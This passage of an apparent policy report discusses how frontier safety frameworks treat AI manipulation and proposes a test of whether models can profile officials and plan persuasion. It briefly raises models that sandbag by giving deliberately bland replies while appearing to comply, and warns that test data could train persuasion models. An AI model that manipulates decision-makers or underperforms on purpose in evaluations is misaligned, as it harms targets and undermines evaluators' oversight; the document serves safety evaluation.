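Google uses these studies when it decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of "critical capability levels" that September, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings, enough that it would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to outsiders, Google would have to argue in writing that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

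According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it did not reach the lower threshold that would trigger a closer look. Comparing each model only with the previous one could miss a large improvement made up of small steps, none of them significant on its own. The framework concentrates on harmful outcomes, so a model that constantly attempted manipulation and always failed would not reach the critical capability level.

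OpenAI moved in the other direction. Its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent document, tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025. In two of the company's tests, described by Kowal and colleagues, a model tries to get another model to donate money or to say a particular word. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. That may work for mass propaganda, which investigators can see spreading, but a persuasion plan for one minister would leave them much less to find.

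The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. The risk as described includes targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. Studies of anonymous volunteers are reasonable evidence about large populations but weak evidence about decision-makers.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a binding ban on manipulative techniques and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, it applies only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm to test whether a model can cause it, so Akbulut and colleagues' study uses small losses as a stand-in. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this exemption would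 probably cover an intelligence service's own profiling software.

### Profiles and plans

These tests don't cover most of the fisheries analyst's work. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation and the DeepMind studies give the model no profile of the person it is talking to. *A Thousand Faces* and Ψ-Bench include detailed personal descriptions, but of simulated people. None of them scores a model on profiling an identified official or writing a persuasion plan for one. A company or an intelligence service may have run such a test without publishing it.

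Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude the use of a model to prepare someone else's influence campaign. Google's capability level has a similar gap, because it refers to changes that result from interactions with the model. If a delegation used a model's plan to persuade a minister but did all the talking itself, it is unclear whether her change of mind would count, because she would never interact with the model.

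Skill in conversation may not carry over to planning. During a conversation, a model can discover what the other person cares about and correct its mistakes, whereas a plan has to be right beforehand, or at least tell the delegation what to find out. A model that the health volunteers found boring might still notice from the minister's speeches that three fishing ports worry her most, and advise the delegation to discuss them first.

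King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind will next study audio, video and images, along with models that can take actions, and is exploring how to test higher-stakes conversations ethically. Personalisation is a smaller part of the company's plans, though Akbulut and colleagues mention highly personalised techniques as a subject for future work.

Researchers could adapt *A Thousand Faces* into a first test of profiling, since each simulated person has both public posts and a hidden history. A model would profile each person from the posts alone, and the tester would compare the profile with the history. This would be much easier than profiling a minister, because the posts were written to fit the history, whereas an adviser may have written the minister's speeches to fit the party's line.

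An experiment like DeepMind's could measure how persuasive one of GoLaxy's invented personas is, but not whether the dossier behind it is accurate or gives the persona any advantage.

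## Designing a test of profile-building and persuasion planning

Testers would have to follow the same people from profile to decision to find out whether a profile is accurate and whether it gives a persuader any advantage. One evaluation could do this in three separately scored stages. The first would compare the profiles with what those people and their acquaintances report, the second would score forecasts of what the people do, and the third would measure whether plans based on the profiles change a harmless decision. This proposal is based on what worked and failed in earlier studies, and some of its numbers are judgement calls.

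The subjects would be former officials, local councillors and company executives who agree to stand in for real decision-makers. Like the fisheries minister, they leave a public record, such as council recordings or calls with investors. Researchers could also ask them to fill in a questionnaire, which they couldn't do with the minister. Recruitment is difficult but possible. Wyatt and Silvester persuaded British local politicians to answer a long questionnaire, and *Elitism versus Populism* (Bram, 2025) reports five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public.

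### Profiles and forecasts

In stage one, each stand-in fills out a full-length Big Five questionnaire, and at least five people who know the stand-in well rate them on the same questionnaire without conferring. If one acquaintance's rating has a reliability of .30, the average of five has a reliability of about .68. Testers should score the profiles against the self-reports and the acquaintances' ratings separately, since the two have different biases.

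The model gets only the public record up to a fixed date. Testers then correlate its trait ratings with the questionnaire scores across people, one trait at a time, because correlating across traits within one person makes even a generic profile look good. They also compare each profile with the questionnaire scores of a different person from the same party and job. Suppose the agreeableness ratings correlate at .35 with the right people's scores and at .15 with the wrong people's. The .15 comes from knowing party and job, and only the improvement over it reflects knowledge of the individual.

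About 85 people would be enough to distinguish a correlation of .3 from zero, but the 95 percent interval would run from roughly .09 to .48. With 400 people, the interval would run from .21 to .39, narrow enough to compare models.

Stage two uses decisions that stand-ins were going to make anyway, such as councillors' votes, along with a few small choices involving money. The model gives a probability for each choice, and testers seal the forecasts before the decision is made. They then compare the model's Brier score with that of forecasts based on party, office and past record. Testers should pick the votes in advance by a fixed rule, such as taking only motions on which parties let their members vote freely. Otherwise most of the votes will be easy to predict.

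Detecting a small improvement requires many votes. If a profile lowers the average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.19, and the improvement varies from vote to vote with a standard deviation of 0.15, testers would need about 1,770 independent votes for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Two hundred councillors voting twenty times each would supply 4,000 votes, but members of the same council hear the same debate and react to the same news, so those votes count as fewer than 4,000 independent ones.

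### A plan and a harmless decision

Stage three needs a decision that is real but harmless. For example, each stand-in could divide £20 of the testers' money between two reputable charities, hear an argument for one of them, and then have a chance to change the split. The testers would measure how much money the stand-in moves.

One model writes the persuasion plan, listing the arguments to lead with, the objections to expect and any questions to ask first. A separate messenger, either a trained person or a second model with fixed instructions, carries out the plan without knowing whose profile it came from. The roles are separate because a planner who also did the talking might make up for a bad plan with conversational skill. Every planner gets the same fact sheet about the charities and may use only true claims, so none can do better by inventing facts.

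Caffier and colleagues provide a good template because they rotated the charities among the different kinds of appeal, so that a charity's popularity couldn't favour any one kind. But each participant saw six appeals and made all their donations from the same bonus, so giving to one charity left less for the others. Giving each decision its own budget would solve this.

### Six ways of preparing a plan

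The same six groups can serve in all three stages, with profiles or forecasts in place of plans where appropriate.

| Group | What the planner has |
|---|---|
| No profile | The model has the fact sheet only |
| Demographics only | The model also has the person's age, sex, party and job |
| Shuffled profile | The model has a profile of a different stand-in |
| Correct profile | The model has a profile of this stand-in |
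| Human analyst | An analyst has the public record and a search engine, but no language model |
| Analyst with the model | An analyst has all of that and the model |

Comparing the correct profile with the shuffled one isolates the effect of knowledge about the specific person, because the two profiles have the same length, format and apparent confidence and differ only in whom they describe. Comparing analysts with and without the model measures uplift. Comparing the correct profile with the demographics group shows whether psychological detail adds anything to four easily available facts.

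The test also needs a group with no profile, because a correct profile can beat a shuffled one without beating a general argument, as happened with GPT-4's messages about NATO. This group can also reveal a benefit unrelated to the profile's accuracy. If plans based on correct and shuffled profiles both move £5 on average and plans written with no profile move £3, then telling the model to tailor its message helped, regardless of whose profile it used.

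Testers should draw the shuffled profile at random from people with the same party and job, since a profile of someone's demographic opposite would be too easy to beat. For the fisheries minister, they should use a profile of another fisheries minister, preferably one from her own party.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that a control group with web access may get AI help anyway, because search engines now include AI. Testers would therefore have to log what the analysts use. They can't hide from analysts whether the model is available, and analysts who expect it to help may work differently. But testers can keep the messengers and the stand-ins from knowing whether an analyst had the model.

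Skilled analysts are also scarce, and another plan from the same analyst adds less information than a plan from a new one. Suppose twenty analysts in each group write twenty plans each, and 5 percent of the variation in results comes from differences between analysts. The 400 plans in each group then provide only about as much information as 205 independent plans.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's work. That is sensible advice for a test with a few dozen analysts. Recordings might show that the model saves them days of reading, or that they copy its mistakes. The paper's other reason is that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. But a company with a release threshold for manipulation needs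 something close to one, and describing how analysts work can't show whether their plans persuaded anybody.

### How many people

For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided 5 percent test, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is about

15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. If each stand-in makes several decisions, some under a correct profile and some under a shuffled one, each person serves as their own comparison and the total falls to about

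15.7 × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ (*m* × *d*²)

where *m* is the number of decisions under each kind of plan and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's decisions. The last column assumes five decisions of each kind and a correlation of .5.

| Effect | One decision each, people per group | Ten decisions each, people in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 160 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 1,740 |

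The smallest effect may be the most realistic because it is the earlier estimate for a profile about as accurate as those based on Facebook posts.

Real decision-makers could never fill the middle column, because the world has only about 200 heads of government and few would volunteer. Even a much broader definition of decision-maker would supply too few people. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven surveys from 2004 to 2024 that reached 4,852 foreign-policy elites in total, or about 690 per survey. An experiment that split 690 people into two equal groups could reliably detect only effects above about 0.21 standard deviations.

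Repeated decisions recover a lot of this lost precision, but the figures in the last column are optimistic. If the correlation between a person's decisions is .2 instead of .5, every figure rises by 60 percent. The figures are also based on the assumption that the right profile helps equally with everyone. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2, the test needs about 190 people instead of 160. By the tenth decision, participants may also have worked out what the messages have in common. And collecting more choices from forty former officials doesn't extend the sample beyond those forty people.

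Repetition also cannot show whether a profile works on one individual, because detecting an effect of 0.2 in a single minister, with the same correlation of .5, would take nearly 200 decisions under each of two plans.

Most existing uplift studies are too small for this work. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies, and the studies discussed had a median of 110 participants. With two groups of 55, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more. Some effects of AI are that large. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which is about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, includes a study in which models made 57 novices about four times as accurate. Research on personalised persuasion has found no effects nearly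 as large.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI, which would require about 70 percent more people. It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks, but persuasion research has benchmarks, and they are much lower. It also reports that replications in the social sciences typically find less than half the original effect, so a tester whose pilot finds 0.2 should plan for 0.1 at most.

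A practical reason to use a model as the messenger is that human persuaders add to the cost. The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) called for 1,050 people, including 300 persuaders, to detect an effect of about 0.27 with 90 percent power.

A cheaper preliminary experiment could show whether stage three is worth running. Testers would give the planner profiles based on ordinary volunteers' own questionnaires, which are likely to be far more accurate than any remote profile. If those don't beat shuffled profiles with 1,570 people per group, personality scores inferred from speeches almost certainly won't. A public record might still help, because it can reveal facts that no Big Five questionnaire covers, such as that a councillor has spent ten years defending the local library.

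### Grading plans instead

Some testers won't be able to run stage three and will ask experts to grade the written plans instead. This is a much weaker test, because experts are poor judges of what persuades. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024), 1,524 political practitioners predicted the effects of 172 messages and barely beat chance.

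Other results are less discouraging. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners forecast the effects of seven public health messages better than laypeople did, but all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better at identifying the most effective interventions and academics at identifying the least effective. A panel could include both practitioners, such as former negotiators, and academics, such as persuasion researchers.

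Asking the audience how persuasive a message is can't replace testing its effect either. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* found that people rated several messages about COVID-19 as more persuasive than a standard one, but none of the four messages tested afterward consistently did better at changing intentions.

Language models would be the cheapest graders, but their scores may not predict persuasion well. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 1,035 conversations between people and a chatbot on nine measures taken from earlier tests of manipulation and persuasion. Only one measure, a simple rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how far people's beliefs moved. The correlation was .14, which means the rating explained about 2 percent of the variation in belief change.

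Models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them directly to predict each person's final belief, with correlations of .38 to .46 between predicted and actual changes. But those models were given the person's starting position and the whole conversation, including the person's replies. The starting position alone probably explains some of their success, since someone who begins at 95 on a 100-point scale can hardly move up. A grader of plans has no replies to read because the conversation hasn't happened yet. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four models.

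If testers use grades, the graders should see the stand-in's public record and the plan, but not the profile or which group the plan came from. Someone should first put all the plans into the same format, since graders could easily tell an analyst's notes from a model's tidy headings. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper suggests requiring agreement between graders above .70 on a standard reliability measure.

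A written rubric helps graders agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two models judged the severity of the same 171 test items on clinical notes, and their agreement was only .18, where 0 is chance. A different pair of graders, using a rubric, reached .66. The rubric also made the grades harsher, which shows how much a grade can depend on the instructions. Graders can also agree while measuring the wrong thing. If the rubric rewards plans that mention the target's childhood, graders will agree on which plans mention it, whether or not those plans persuade anyone.

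The only way to check the grades is to carry out some of the graded plans and see whether those with better grades change decisions more. Until someone does this, a high grade is evidence only that experts think well of a plan. If the plans' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, even perfect grades will correlate at only about .1 with individual decisions, and detecting that correlation takes about 780 plans, each tried on a different person.

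### Refusals, recall and thresholds

A model may refuse to profile a named councillor or to write a plan for influencing one. Refusals protect people, but they can hide an ability that someone else could bring out by removing the safeguards. If the model's plans add 0.10 standard deviations when it complies, but it refuses 40 percent of requests, an ordinary user gains 0.06 on average, while a user with a copy without safeguards gains 0.10. Testers should report both figures, so the developer has to supply a version without refusal training in a secure setting. That version would also help testers detect replies that appear to comply but are deliberately bland.

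Testers also need to keep the same version of the model throughout. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model had begun to refuse more often after an update that didn't change its name. If that happened during a three-month study, the last stand-ins might face a noticeably different planner from the first.

Training-data recall is less of a problem with stand-ins than with famous leaders, because the questionnaire answers are private and the decisions haven't been made yet. A former official's reputation could still inflate the profile's accuracy, so testers should run the name-only check on every stand-in and report results for well-known and obscure stand-ins separately.

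Before collecting any data, the testers should publish what result would count as a usable capability. The table gives plausible starting values.

| Task | Comparison | Smallest difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Correct against shuffled profile | .10 higher correlation, averaged over the five traits |
| Forecasting | Correct profile against party, office and past record | 5 percent lower Brier score |
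| Persuasion | Correct profile against both shuffled and no profile | 0.1 standard deviations |
| Uplift in planning | Analyst with the model against analyst alone | 0.1 standard deviations |

Other values would be just as defensible, as long as nobody changes them after seeing the results. Each task should also have its own verdict. The testers can declare a capability present if the estimate exceeds the threshold and its 95 percent interval excludes zero, and absent if the whole interval lies below the threshold. Any other result is inconclusive. With 1,570 people per group, the verdict has an 80 percent chance of being "absent" if the plan has no effect. A study of 110 people would almost never rule out an effect of 0.1. STREAM (ChemBio) rightly asks testers to state what their sample was too small to show.

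### Stand-ins, consent and the spread of the method

Results from councillors, used as stand-ins, could overstate or understate how well a model would do with a head of state. A head of state's advisers and public promises should make persuasion harder, but there is also much more material about a head of state, which should make the profile better.

There is some evidence that elites respond to messages much as ordinary citizens do. In a 2022 meta-analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how the two groups responded to the same experiments, and only 19 of 162 differences were statistically significant. But as Guntermann and Lenz (2022) point out in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior"*, only 28 of the treatments significantly affected the public and only 30 affected elites. When a message affects neither group, their responses will look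 alike, but this doesn't show that they would respond alike to a message that worked.

Testers can make the stand-ins' situation more realistic. Some stand-ins could announce their choice to colleagues before hearing the argument, so that changing it could hurt their standing. Others could receive the message only through an assistant, who decides what to pass on. If a correct profile no longer helps persuade them under these conditions, it probably would not help with a minister who has a whole department around her.

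Consent creates a different difficulty, because people who know they have been studied may resist persuasion. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with 24 people and secretly received their heart rate and pupil size in half the conversations. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive in those conversations, on a seven-point scale. After the researchers told them about the sensors, the advantage shrank to 0.33 points. However, the announcement always came halfway through the session, so fatigue or familiarity could also explain the drop. The study found no clear evidence that the announcement reduced the effect on participants' opinions, as opposed to their ratings, but such evidence was very unlikely with only 24 people.

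Some people also change their minds when they learn afterwards that they were being persuaded. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with a chatbot's help and could either keep it or take a dollar. After they learned that the chatbot had been promoting certain books, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points. By contrast, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 study of more than 12,000 people in which revealing the hypothesis did not alter the experiments' results. That result may not apply to profiling, because learning that somebody has profiled you is more personal than learning a researcher's hypothesis.

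Giving every group the same consent form would keep the comparison fair. Participants would know that a planner may have analyzed their public record, but not whether the message they received drew on it. The measured effect might still be smaller than it would be on an unsuspecting minister. Testers could estimate this difference by telling some volunteers only that messages may vary and telling others exactly what information the planner has. All volunteers would receive a full explanation at the end.

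The test could also spread the capability it measures, and this objection is harder to answer. A file of several thousand plans, each with a profile and a measured result, would be excellent training data for a persuasion model. Even a simple ranking of methods would save a propagandist some work. But companies like GoLaxy appear to be building dossiers already, and without a test nobody can tell a government whether to worry about them. The risk also comes mostly from the plans and their results. A finding that profiles of councillors correlate at .3 with their questionnaires would not help a manipulator. This is a reason to publish the first two stages in full and the third only in part. It is also a reason to cancel the third if the questionnaire profiles fail and the public records offer little else to work with.

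### Ethical limits

No living official should be the target of a persuasion plan about public business, including council votes, even if the official consents, because their constituents haven't agreed to it. Councillors can take part as private people deciding where £20 goes, but nobody should build a profile of an official who hasn't volunteered. Testers should also keep forecasts of council votes sealed until after the vote, since a lobbyist could use them.

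The profiles should leave out health, sexuality and psychiatric diagnosis, which were the least reliable parts of the old intelligence profiles. The plans should not use threats or false urgency, or exploit a bereavement or an illness. The test therefore won't measure what a ruthless persuader could gain by such methods, and testers should accept that gap. Acquaintances need a guarantee that the stand-in will never see their individual ratings.

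Participants should be able to withdraw at any time and to reverse their choice once they know how the message was made. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with an explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood it, and an ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Both the quiz and the independent supervision are worth copying, especially if the tester is the company that made the model.

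Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access to results, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. The public could see the design, sample sizes, refusal rates and scores with their intervals. Regulators and a few approved evaluators could inspect the plans on the tester's machines, without taking copies, and recalculate the results. The prompts that produced the most effective plans should also stay on those machines. Once the checks are complete, the tester should delete the individual profiles, because a councillor who served as a stand-in may be a minister ten years later.
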